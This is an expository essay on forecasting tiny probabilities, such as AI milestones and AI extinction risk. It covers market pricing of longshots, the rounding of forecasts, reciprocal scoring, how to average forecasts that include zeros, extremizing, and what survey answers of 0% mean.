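Traders on a market correct a price when they expect to profit from doing so, rather than submitting probabilities to be scored. For unlikely events, the profit is often too small to make the trade worthwhile.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system reaches some milestone within a year. The true chance is 0.1%, but the contract's price is 3 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "No" for 97 cents and receive 99.9 cents on average, a return of 3.0% over the year. An account that pays 4% interest earns more without risking the 97 cents, so the trader leaves the price alone. Buying "No" would earn more than the account only if the contract's price rose above 3.9 cents.

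The longer the wait, the larger the error that can survive:

| Time until the contract pays | Highest price not worth correcting, if the true chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 cents |
| 1 year | 3.9 cents |
| 5 years | 18 cents |
| 10 years | 32 cents |

These figures assume that traders earn no interest on money tied up in contracts. An exchange that paid the full market rate on that money would remove the effect.

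Forgone interest explains why nobody pushes the price down, but not why anyone would pay 3 cents for a contract worth a tenth of a cent in the first place. Gamblers have long done the equivalent at racetracks, where bets on outsiders lose more on average than bets on favourites, a pattern economists call the longshot bias. People may enjoy risking a small stake for a large prize, or they may have trouble telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 30 chance. Some buyers may also want insurance against the event, and paying more than the expected loss for insurance can be sensible.

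Fees reduce the reward for correcting a price still further. An early fee schedule on file with the US futures regulator shows that Kalshi charged

$$\text{fee} = 0.07 \times C \times P \times (1-P)$$

dollars for C contracts at a price of P dollars, rounded up to the next cent. On 100 "No" contracts at 97 cents, the fee is 21 cents. That is 7% of the $3 the trader hopes to make, and it lowers the expected return from 3.0% to 2.8%. On a single contract the formula gives a fifth of a cent, which rounding turns into a full cent, a third of the possible profit. Kalshi now pays rebates to keep rounding from systematically overcharging traders.

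Where the smallest price step is one cent, traders can't bid a tenth of a cent, the right price for a contract that pays $1 if a one-in-a-thousand event happens. The lowest possible bid is 1 cent, and a trader who accepts it puts up 99 cents to make 0.9 cents on average.

Play-money markets have the same problem. Evan Daniel, who had taken part in prediction markets for over 20 years, sought funding on Manifund for a project to fix extreme prices on Manifold. He wrote that it was very difficult to get markets more confident than about 95%, and that distortion began by 90%.

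Another user, Isaac King, replied that the core problem was the rate of return, because traders who can earn more elsewhere have no reason to bet against a price under 3% on a market with more than a month to run. King put the average growth of Manifold's play money at about 4% a month. At that rate, a market with a month to run can stay as mispriced as one with a year to run would at 4% annual interest. King later conceded that many markets stayed mispriced even though correcting them would have returned more than 4% a month, so forgone returns can't be the whole explanation.

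Daniel's remedy was to group unlikely events and let people bet on how many of them would happen. Suppose ten independent events each have a true chance of 0.1% within a year, so the chance of at least one is about 1%. With interest at 4%, traders would profit from betting against "at least one" until its price fell to 4.8 cents. That is about 0.5% per event, compared with up to 3.9% when each event trades alone, because the traders lose a year's interest once instead of ten times.

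King objected that grouped markets don't make returns competitive. In this example, the group's price would still be nearly five times too high. Manifold staff and users who reviewed the project for funding mostly liked its aim, but by January they all valued the work at zero because they saw no progress.

A price of 3 cents on an AI milestone a year away is therefore compatible with a true chance of 3% or 0.1%. It is better evidence that the chance is not as high as 20%, because a trader who believed it was 20% could buy the contract for 3 cents and expect to make several times the stake. The interest traders lose by tying up their money can keep long-dated prices far too high for years, but it does not keep them too low by a similar amount.

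### Do finer forecasts carry more information?

Letting people enter 0.1% is useful only if the events they put at 0.1% happen less often than those they put at 1%. Friedman and colleagues examined the same issue for larger probabilities. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

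The forecasters favoured round numbers, much as survey respondents do. About half of the forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins that matched the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty in words. They then moved every forecast to the middle of its bin and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

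| Bins | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, narrow at both ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three of equal width | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two of equal width | 31.4% | 562.0% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' average losses. Their median losses were 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. Their original scores were also so good that even a small absolute loss is a large percentage loss. Still, coarser numbers made the forecasts worse, and the best forecasters lost the most.

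Once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy, education and numeracy test scores did not predict whose forecasts lost the most accuracy when rounded. Rounding did more harm to the forecasts of people who had answered more questions or taken an hour's training in probability, because the finer distinctions they made had improved their accuracy.

The first two rows of the table matter most for small probabilities. Both schemes have seven bins, but the first scheme's lowest bin ends at 5%, while the equal bins are each about 14 points wide. With the narrow end bins, superforecasters avoided most of the loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of their extra information lay near 0% and 100%. In the lowest equal bin, where every forecast up to 14% was rounded to about 7%, their Brier scores worsened by 86% on average.

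In that bin, rounding made the Brier scores of forecasters as a whole 3.4% worse on average but slightly improved the score on the median question. It improved both the average and the median log score. These forecasters had evidently given some very low probabilities to events that happened, and raising those forecasts to 7% improved the log score more than raising the rest worsened it.

None of this evidence covers forecasts below 1%. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven equal probability bins, each about nine percentage points wide. The log-score test treated forecasts of 0% as 1%, which removed the difference between them. The Brier score barely changes with differences this small. If the true probability is 0.1%, forecasting 1% instead adds an expected 0.000081, less than a thousandth of the superforecasters' average score of 0.093.

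Tests on Metaculus data have rounded forecasts as odds instead of percentages, and accuracy fell as the rounding became coarser. A weighted forecast that Metaculus calculated from its users' answers seemed to lose accuracy at finer levels of rounding than the plain community forecast did, which suggests it contained more detail, though the difference was hard to read from the charts.

Rounding is an imperfect test because it sometimes improves a forecast's score by luck, as when 75% becomes 77% and the event then happens. In small samples, this luck makes the results erratic. A later variant of the test avoids this problem by converting forecasts to log-odds, adding random noise many times, and averaging the scores. The log score then falls steadily as the noise grows. Log-odds also suit small probabilities better than percentages do, but Metaculus data from before January 2023 contain only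 whole percentages, and later data go no lower than 0.1%.

The log penalties calculated earlier also measure the average evidence that each question supplies, so we can use them to estimate how much data a proper test would need. If the true chance is 0.1%, the test would need about 440 independent questions before its results could be expected to favour 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one. If the true chance is 1%, it would need about 210 to favour 1% by the same margin. The XPT had 172 questions by the most generous count, and many of those will not resolve for decades.

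### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Brier scores, log scores and market contracts all depend on a known outcome, but if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or settle the contracts. To get around this, the XPT gave bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers compare a person's answer with the typical answer of other skilled forecasters, who consider the same question separately. Participants can't see those answers or agree on one in advance, so their best guide is usually the evidence that the others will also look at. If they expect the others to be careful and well informed, they have a reason to look carefully for the right answer in order to match the group.

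Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They divided participants into three groups and gave them questions that would resolve soon enough to check. The first group had no reward for accuracy. The second earned more for being close to the actual outcome, and the third for being close to the forecasts of skilled forecasters. The third group did about as well as the second, and both did better than the first.

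That is encouraging for questions on which skilled forecasters are roughly right. The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can reward a shared error. Suppose the skilled forecasters all answer 1% because they think in whole numbers. A participant with good grounds for 0.01% then gets the best score by answering 1%, and so does a participant with good grounds for 20%. Private knowledge improves a participant's score only if the skilled forecasters are likely to have it too. In an ordinary tournament, the outcome would eventually expose the error, but reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that can't be resolved in time.

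Forecasts can also depend on which group participants are paid to match. On extinction from AI by 2100, a participant paid to match the XPT's experts would have reason to give an answer eight times as high as one paid to match its superforecasters, even if both held the same beliefs about AI.

Reciprocal scoring also needs a rule for measuring how close a guess is to its target. Squared error barely penalizes misses near zero, as in the Brier score. If the target is 0.1%, a guess of 1% loses only 0.000081, too little to justify an hour's thought. Measuring the gap in log-odds would make this miss as large as guessing about 9% when the target is 1%.

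## How does combining many forecasts treat zeros and very small numbers?

Most published AI probabilities combine the answers of dozens or thousands of people. If all the answers lie between 20% and 80%, the results of the usual formulas differ by only a few percentage points. If some people answer 30% and others 0.1%, the results can differ by a factor of ten or more, and a single answer of 0% can make the combined probability 0%.

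### Five forecasts, four averages

Five forecasters put the probability of an AI milestone at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 7.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then average the other three | 2.0% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, and convert back to a probability | 0% |

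The highest answer accounts for 6 of the mean's 7.2 percentage points. The low answers barely affect the mean. If the second forecaster had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the mean would have fallen from 7.22% to 7.20%. The median depends only on the middle of the ordered answers, so it would still be 1% if the two lowest forecasters had both said 0.9%.

For n forecasters, the geometric mean of odds is

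$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the log-odds, so a move from 1% to 0.1% counts about as much as a move from 10% to 1%. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, because the product of the odds is then zero. A single forecast of 100% makes the combined forecast 100%, and if a group contains both, the geometric mean is undefined. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that software that returns 50% in that case is following a convention, not the formula.

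### Repairing one answer

Such clashes are normal in large forecasting projects. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, analysed forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 questions about world politics. Every question received at least one forecast of 0% and one of 100%. Anyone averaging log-odds must therefore first decide how to handle the zeros. The choice affects the five forecasts as follows.

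| Treatment of the 0% answer | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 2.1% |
| Replace it with 2% | 2.1% |
| Replace it with 1% | 1.8% |
| Replace it with 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Replace it with 0.01% | 0.74% |
| Replace it with 0.000001% | 0.12% |

Satopää and colleagues changed 0% to 1%. They cite one earlier study that used 2% and another that discarded forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%. The larger replacements can change the order of the forecasts when other people have given answers between zero and the replacement value. In the example, replacing 0% with 1% moves the most sceptical forecaster above the one who said 0.1%.

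Replacing the zero with 0.5% is reasonable if the forecaster was rounding to whole numbers, but an analyst who thinks the forecaster meant "practically impossible" might use 0.000001%. With the same five answers, the combined forecast is 1.6% using the first replacement and 0.12% using the second.

The value substituted for 0% matters more when more forecasters give that answer. If m of n forecasters answered 0%, making the substitute ten times smaller divides the combined odds by 10 to the power m/n. The odds fall by about 2% if one forecaster in a hundred answered 0%, by a factor of 1.6 if one in five did, and by a factor of 3.2 if half did. At least half of ESPAI's respondents answered 0% when asked about the automation of all occupations within ten years, so a geometric mean of those raw answers would largely reflect the analyst's guess about what 0% meant.

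In the time-series study, the choice of replacement value for zeros made little difference as long as it was reasonable. But the forecasters entered whole percentages, a typical question had about 700 forecasters, and the main accuracy comparison used Brier scores, which are nearly the same for forecasts of 1% and 0.1%. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about near-zero probabilities than about election forecasts.

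Trimming removes a single zero, so there is no need to replace it. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five forecasts and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the other three gives 0.8%. If two of the five were zero, one would remain after trimming and make the geometric mean zero.

### Making the combined forecast more extreme

An average can't be lower than the lowest answer that went into it. Extremizing removes this limit by pushing the combined forecast further from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 turns 60% into 65%, but it turns the 0.74% in the table into 0.06%, less than a tenth as much.

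Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why making a combined forecast more extreme might improve it. Random error is lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the best available forecast is 1%, a person's forecast can be at most one point too low but up to 99 points too high, so the errors raise the mean. The median is unaffected if people err in each direction equally often.

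Their other reason applies to the median too. Sensible forecasters know that they are missing some of the evidence, so they keep their answers closer to 50% than their own evidence alone would suggest. If they are missing different evidence, the group as a whole has more than any one member, and the combined forecast should be further from 50% than a typical individual's.

Baron and colleagues looked for the best extremizing power on 80 two-outcome questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. For the mean forecast, it was 2.43 among forecasters who rated themselves more expert and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, it was 1.78 and 2.34, respectively. These results fit both reasons, since the median needed less correction than the mean and self-rated experts needed less than the others. Extremizing the experts' mean improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148.

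However, they chose the powers after the outcomes were known. They also left out one question because it was a near miss and another because it seemed misleading and the mean was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most harm on questions where the crowd is confidently wrong, so leaving out even one or two of them makes the method look better than it is.

#### If everyone has read the same papers

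Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a coin example to show why it matters whether forecasters have separate evidence. A coin is drawn at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and it lands heads when flipped. A forecaster who sees the flip should give a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If each saw a different flip of that coin and both flips landed heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in both cases, so no formula can find the right answer from the forecasts alone.

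Near zero, the correct combined forecast depends enormously on whether the forecasters share the same evidence. Suppose five forecasters all start at 10%, and each reads a report that lowers their estimate to 1%. If they all read the same report, the combined forecast should be 1%. If they read five independent reports, each report divides the odds by 11, and the combined forecast should be about one in 1.4 million.

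Forecasters of AI milestones mostly draw on the same published papers, test results and company announcements, which is a reason to extremize their combined forecast only a little. In the information-diversity paper, Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because the members are well informed and share what they know. XPT participants also worked in teams.

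One reply is that two people who read the same paper may rely on different parts of it, which the information-diversity model treats as different information. But the model also assumes that forecasters share a starting point and differ only in the evidence they use. XPT participants exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed each other's minds, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from different starting assumptions. Extremizing can't recover hidden evidence from such disagreements.

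#### Away from what?

Pushing a forecast away from 50% makes sense if people would start at 50% without evidence. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes extremizing more precisely as moving a forecast directly away from a prior probability, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the equivalent point for forecasts of quantities. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) includes the base rate known to the experts in its formulas for the same reason.

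With log-odds written as ℓ, the base rate's log-odds as b, and the power as a, the adjusted version is

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = b + a\,(\ell - b)$$

If the base rate for our milestone is 0.1%, a combined forecast of 0.74% means that the forecasters' evidence raised the probability. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 should then raise it further, to 2.0%, but the usual formula lowers it to 0.06%. The two results differ by a factor of about 30. Whether extremizing should raise or lower the forecast depends on the base rate, which nobody has established for most AI milestones.

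This problem may not show up in tests on world politics. In the time-series study, Satopää and colleagues reversed some questions so that 83 of the 166 events counted as having happened, which made 50% the right starting point.

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden defend extremizing more formally in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They prove that moving an average away from its baseline by a fixed factor gives a better worst-case guarantee than plain averaging, provided that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the last. They recommend a factor of about 1.73 for large groups. Their theorem concerns estimates of quantities, so applying it to the log-odds of an event is an extrapolation.

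### When one high forecast should count

The mean is the right formula when one of several accounts of the world is correct and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues show that the overall probability is then the average of the probabilities under each account, weighted by the chance that the account is correct. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

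The gap between the simple average and the geometric mean of odds widens quickly as the lower forecast shrinks. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a $10 million loss at 10% and another puts it at one in a billion. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance is 5% and the expected loss is $500,000. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of 0.001% and an expected loss of about $105. Someone relying on that figure would not pay $50,000 for full protection, even though there is a 50% chance that the first adviser is right and protection is worth $1 million. As long as the advisers are equally likely to be right, the combined probability should not fall below 5%, however small the second adviser's forecast is.

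This argument holds only if the dissenter might know something relevant. Someone who answers 30% to every question also adds six percentage points to the mean of five forecasts.

Even where the mean is right for the coming year, it can mislead people who apply it to later years. If the two advisers put the risk of a disaster at 10% and 0.1% per year, the mean for the coming year is 5.05%. A constant risk of that size would imply an average wait of about 20 years, but the two forecasts imply waits of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. The results differ because each year without a disaster is evidence for the second adviser's forecast. After ten such years, the chance for the next year has dropped to about 2.7%. For long-run decisions, it is safer to work out the consequences under each forecast and average those.

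Supporters of the geometric mean have the opposite worry, that the arithmetic mean ignores what confident sceptics know. If an insider says 0.01% instead of 0.1% and an outsider says 10%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.33%. Tammet and colleagues find that the geometric mean of odds is exact in some cases, such as when two forecasters report the same evidence, or when they have independent evidence but both overstate their log-odds by a factor of two. These cases don't show that it is right for a group in which one person may have the correct model and the others may not.

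Supporters of the geometric mean also value that it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on news before or after they are combined. If the zero among the five forecasts is replaced with 0.01%, and all five people learn of a result that multiplies the odds by 50, the geometric mean is 27% either way. The arithmetic mean is 41% if the forecasts are updated first, but 80% if they are averaged first.

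That consistency is less useful than it seems, because the news should also change how much weight each person gets. It was far less surprising to the person who said 30% than to the person who said 0.01%. If exactly one of the five people is right, and each was equally likely to be right before the news, the correct answer is 80%. The 41% comes from failing to reweight them.

A single extreme forecast, whether 30% or 0%, has little effect on the median. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) shows how much outliers can matter when experts estimate quantities. The experts' errors varied so much that averages might never stabilize, and adding experts made the results worse. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which protects their arithmetic mean from the worst of this, but log-odds have no such limit, so averaging them lacks this protection. Cooke recommends collecting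 whole probability distributions and giving more weight to experts with better track records.

The median has its own weakness in small groups, because it depends on only one or two people's answers. The median of the remaining four forecasts is 0.55% if the forecaster who said 30% drops out, but 3% if the one who said 0% drops out instead.

### How the methods have scored

On questions about world politics, the geometric mean of odds has performed well. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested it on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 questions. It beat both the mean and the median, and an extremized version did better still. The information-diversity paper used forecasts by 44 superforecasters on 123 events, 23 of which happened. The Brier score was 0.132 for the mean, 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds,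 and 0.123 for a formula that estimates how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

Results from 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus support the same conclusion. Lower scores are better in both columns, and the method in every row gives recent forecasts more weight.

| Method | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
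| Arithmetic mean, extremized (power 1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (power 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance. The powers of 1.60 and 1.55 also depend on knowing the outcomes.

For forecasts below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is always at least as extreme as the arithmetic mean, so it will look better whenever a crowd is underconfident. The table suggests this explains most of its advantage, because its lead over the arithmetic mean in the log penalty falls from 0.022 before extremizing to 0.005 when each method is extremized with its best power. Metaculus forecasters have also become less underconfident over time, which leaves less for extremizing to correct.

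Extremizing with too high a power can make forecasts worse in ways that don't show up in the Brier score. On 847 Metaculus questions, extremizing the geometric mean with a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log penalty from 0.370 to 0.386. A few confident forecasts that turn out wrong are enough to produce this pattern.

The choice of formula mattered less than how much weight each forecast got. Giving more weight to recent forecasts cut the geometric mean's log penalty by 0.040, nearly twice the gain from switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean.

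None of these tests shows which method works best for events with a probability below 1%. The Metaculus comparison used whole percentages from 1% to 99%. The superforecaster test changed zeros to 0.1%, but it covered only 123 events and used the Brier score. The geometric mean's record therefore supports using it for a forecast of 10%, but only weakly supports trusting it when it combines widely spread tiny forecasts into 0.1%.

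### Reading a headline figure

ESPAI's milestone forecasts are arithmetic means of fitted curves, while its best-known extinction figures are medians. FRI reports the median of each XPT group. Metaculus shows a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. None of these headline figures is extremized, and none is a geometric mean of odds, which a single forecast of zero would reduce to zero.

A near-zero mean is stronger evidence of agreement than a near-zero median. If the mean is 0.5%, at most one person in twenty can have answered 10% or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.5%. If the median is 0.1%, almost half of the group could have given much higher probabilities. For example, if 51 people answer 0.1% and 49 answer 30%, the median is 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.9% and the arithmetic mean is 15%.

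The mean can be several percent even when the median is 0%, as it was in ESPAI's raw answers about automating all occupations within ten years. The median shows what most researchers answered, but a reader who thinks the minority may be right has reason to look at the mean.

Comparisons between sources should use the same kind of average. ESPAI's mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years was almost three times its median. Comparing that mean with an XPT median would therefore make the ratio between the two groups almost three times too large.

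## Does an answer of 0% mean that the event cannot happen?

A quarter of the researchers who answered ESPAI in 2022 put the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI at 0%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. How an analyst should treat those zeros depends on what the respondents meant, and there are at least five possibilities:

| What the respondent means | How they might put it | A follow-up that would help to show it |
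|---|---|---|
| The event is impossible | "It contradicts something we know" | Ask about much later dates |
| The probability is small, and they rounded it | "One in ten thousand, maybe" | Allow decimals or odds |
| The event isn't worth considering | "I wouldn't plan for that" | Ask whether they would pay for a cheap precaution |
| The question is a bad one | "Nobody can put a number on that" | Offer "don't know" as an answer |
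| They want to show what they think of the idea | "That's science fiction" | Offer a bet |

One person can mean several of these at once.

Ordinary survey data only partly distinguish the possible meanings of a 0% answer. Rounding is the easiest to detect, because a respondent's other answers show how finely they use the scale. Answers for several dates can help show whether a respondent thinks a milestone is impossible. Someone who gives it 0% within 10 years and 10% within 20 evidently thinks it can happen, but not so soon. Zeros for every date are harder to interpret. Even "never" in ESPAI's fixed-probabilities framing isn't a clear claim of impossibility. A respondent who answers "never" when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 10% has said only that it will stay below 10%, and may think it is 5%.

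The 2022 question could also produce zeros by accident. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), respondents had to divide their probability among five outcomes. Someone who gave 40%, 40% and 20% to the three best outcomes had nothing left for the other two, and may have entered 0% for the worst without estimating the chance of extinction.

We cannot reliably identify the last three meanings in the table from the numbers. A respondent who finds the question silly and one who finds the event too remote to bother with both type 0, and their other answers may also be the same.

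A very small answer may also depend more on the deadline than on the event. The AI sceptics whom Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, yet they gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, they answered 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. The 1,000-year question also covers more outcomes, so the increase can't all be due to the longer period, but the sceptics' 0.1% did not mean that they thought AI was safe.

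### What people mean by "unlikely"

Many forecasts reach the public as words, which are also ambiguous near zero. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews several decades of research on these words. When people put a number on "unlikely", they typically choose 30% or less. Groups agree fairly well on average, but individuals differ more than most of them realise. Some phrases are nearly useless, such as "not certain", which people have translated as anything from 5% to 70%.

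Several organisations have tried to fix the meanings by decree:

| Organisation | "Unlikely" | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority | 10–33% | "Almost impossible", 0–1% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 0–33% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |
| NATO | 10–40% | "Highly unlikely", below 10% |

None of these scales distinguishes between probabilities below 1%. An analyst who follows the European scale must use "almost impossible" for both a 1 in 150 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. An analyst who follows NATO's scale must use a single phrase for both of those and for a 9% chance. Teigen notes that readers often interpret such terms differently from their definitions in the official tables.

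Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues also gave people a word and asked which outcome it fitted. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people mostly applied "unlikely" and "improbable" to outcomes with a 0% frequency. For example, they chose an exam grade that no student had received as the "improbable" one, rather than a grade that a few students had received. When people are asked to translate the same word into a number, they give up to 30%.

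Jenkins and colleagues then compared four ways of expressing the same chance: "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word stood alone or came first, people tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct value. When the number stood alone, people no longer favoured the extreme, but most answers still fell on one side of the correct value. A news report that calls an AI milestone "unlikely (20%)" may therefore lead some readers to think it won't happen. The same habit might lead a respondent who considers a milestone merely unlikely to type 0%, but these experiments concerned ranges of outcomes, such as grades, so they are weak evidence about one-off events.

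### Judging possible things impossible

The experiments that bear most directly on judgments of impossibility used young children. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman, 2025) describes the first, in which Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged 4 to 8 whether a person in real life could do various things. Some were impossible, such as walking through a wall, and others were only odd, such as keeping a lion as a pet or making a building shaped like a coffee mug. Four-year-olds judged the odd things impossible nearly as often as the truly impossible ones. Six-year-olds judged the odd things impossible about half the time, and even eight-year-olds accepted them less often than adults did.

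The children might have taken "could" to mean "is allowed to". To check, Pabla and colleagues asked some of their 159 participants, aged 4 to 7, whether anyone had ever had a pet peacock or eaten pickle-flavoured ice cream, and asked the others whether anyone could. The first question isn't about permission, but children in both groups mostly said no. In a second experiment, children heard that somebody claimed to have a pet peacock, and most of their answers denied that such claims could be true. These denials seem to have been sincere, but children don't treat odd events exactly like impossible ones. Other studies found that they take longer to judge odd events and can picture them more easily.

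These results don't show that AI researchers confuse the unlikely with the impossible, since adults know that people can keep peacocks. In a more relevant study by Acierno and colleagues, adults told to think carefully still called immoral acts impossible more than 25% of the time, and hurried adults did so more often. Pabla and colleagues suggest that these adults sometimes took the question to be about what is permissible. A survey respondent who gives 0% to "AI systems will replace judges" may likewise mean that this shouldn't be allowed.

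Psychologists have also proposed that children say no when they can't picture how an event would come about or can't recall a similar one. Telling them about a similar event makes them somewhat more willing to accept that the event could happen. An expert with a minute to spend on each of several milestones might likewise sometimes type 0% because no route to the milestone came to mind.

### Remote at 10%, "not zero" at 15%

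In *Reminiscences*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1968) recalls a conversation from early 1939, soon after chemists in Germany had found that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. If the splitting released more neutrons, it might start a chain reaction, which could make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the matter secret. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and his colleague Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi granted that there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

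Rabi objected to the word "remote", not to the estimate of 10%. Fermi's usage was not unusual, since Teigen gives "remote (< 10%)" as an example of how analysts now pair words with numbers. But "remote" also suggests that people can ignore the possibility, and whether they can depends on the stakes. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative and disagreed only about what that meant. Fermi took it to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in a single afternoon. That doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate, since one in ten events with that probability should happen. Szilard had taken part in the argument and recorded it some two decades later, so the exact words may have changed.

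"Not zero" has become the usual phrase for the risk from AI. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, reportedly used it about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and then gave a figure of about 15%. Without the figure, nobody could have known whether she meant 15% or one in a million, because "not zero" rules out only 0%. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave no figure. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, introduces her answer as revealing how likely she thinks extinction is, but she said only "It's not zero" and that anything more would be guessing. Ibrahim had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war, and she said it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk. Her phrase makes sense as a way of saying that the risk deserves work.

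An answer of 0% can mean that someone considers a risk too small to deserve attention. The software engineer Grady Booch put his estimate at about 0% and likened it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into a corner and suffocate him. Taken literally, that comparison implies a probability with more than 10²⁵ zeros after the decimal point, which no evidence about AI could justify. But it clearly expresses how little he thinks of the worry. Someone who answers 0% and someone who says "not zero" might both have 0.3% in mind and disagree only about whether a 0.3% chance deserves attention.

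### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Some people do mean a tiny number and have an argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument supplies only the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The probability that matters also has to cover the case in which it is not:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

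Here X is the event and A is the proposition that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 99% chance of being sound, and that the event has a one-in-a-million chance if the argument is sound and a 1% chance if it is flawed. The first term is then 0.99 in a million, and the second is 1% of 1%, or 100 in a million. They add up to about 1 in 9,900, and nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

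With the same 99% and 1%, changing the argument's own estimate has these effects:

| Probability if the argument is sound | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.020% |
| One in a million | 0.0101% |
| 0% | 0.0100% |

Doubt about whether the argument behind an estimate is sound hardly matters when the estimate is 1%, but it accounts for most of the final probability when the estimate is one in a million. An argument that the event is impossible therefore gives almost the same result as one that gives it a one-in-a-million chance.

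Careful arguments are sometimes flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. They treat this as a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, since many errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York used about 30 steps to put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated yearly chance of an accident.

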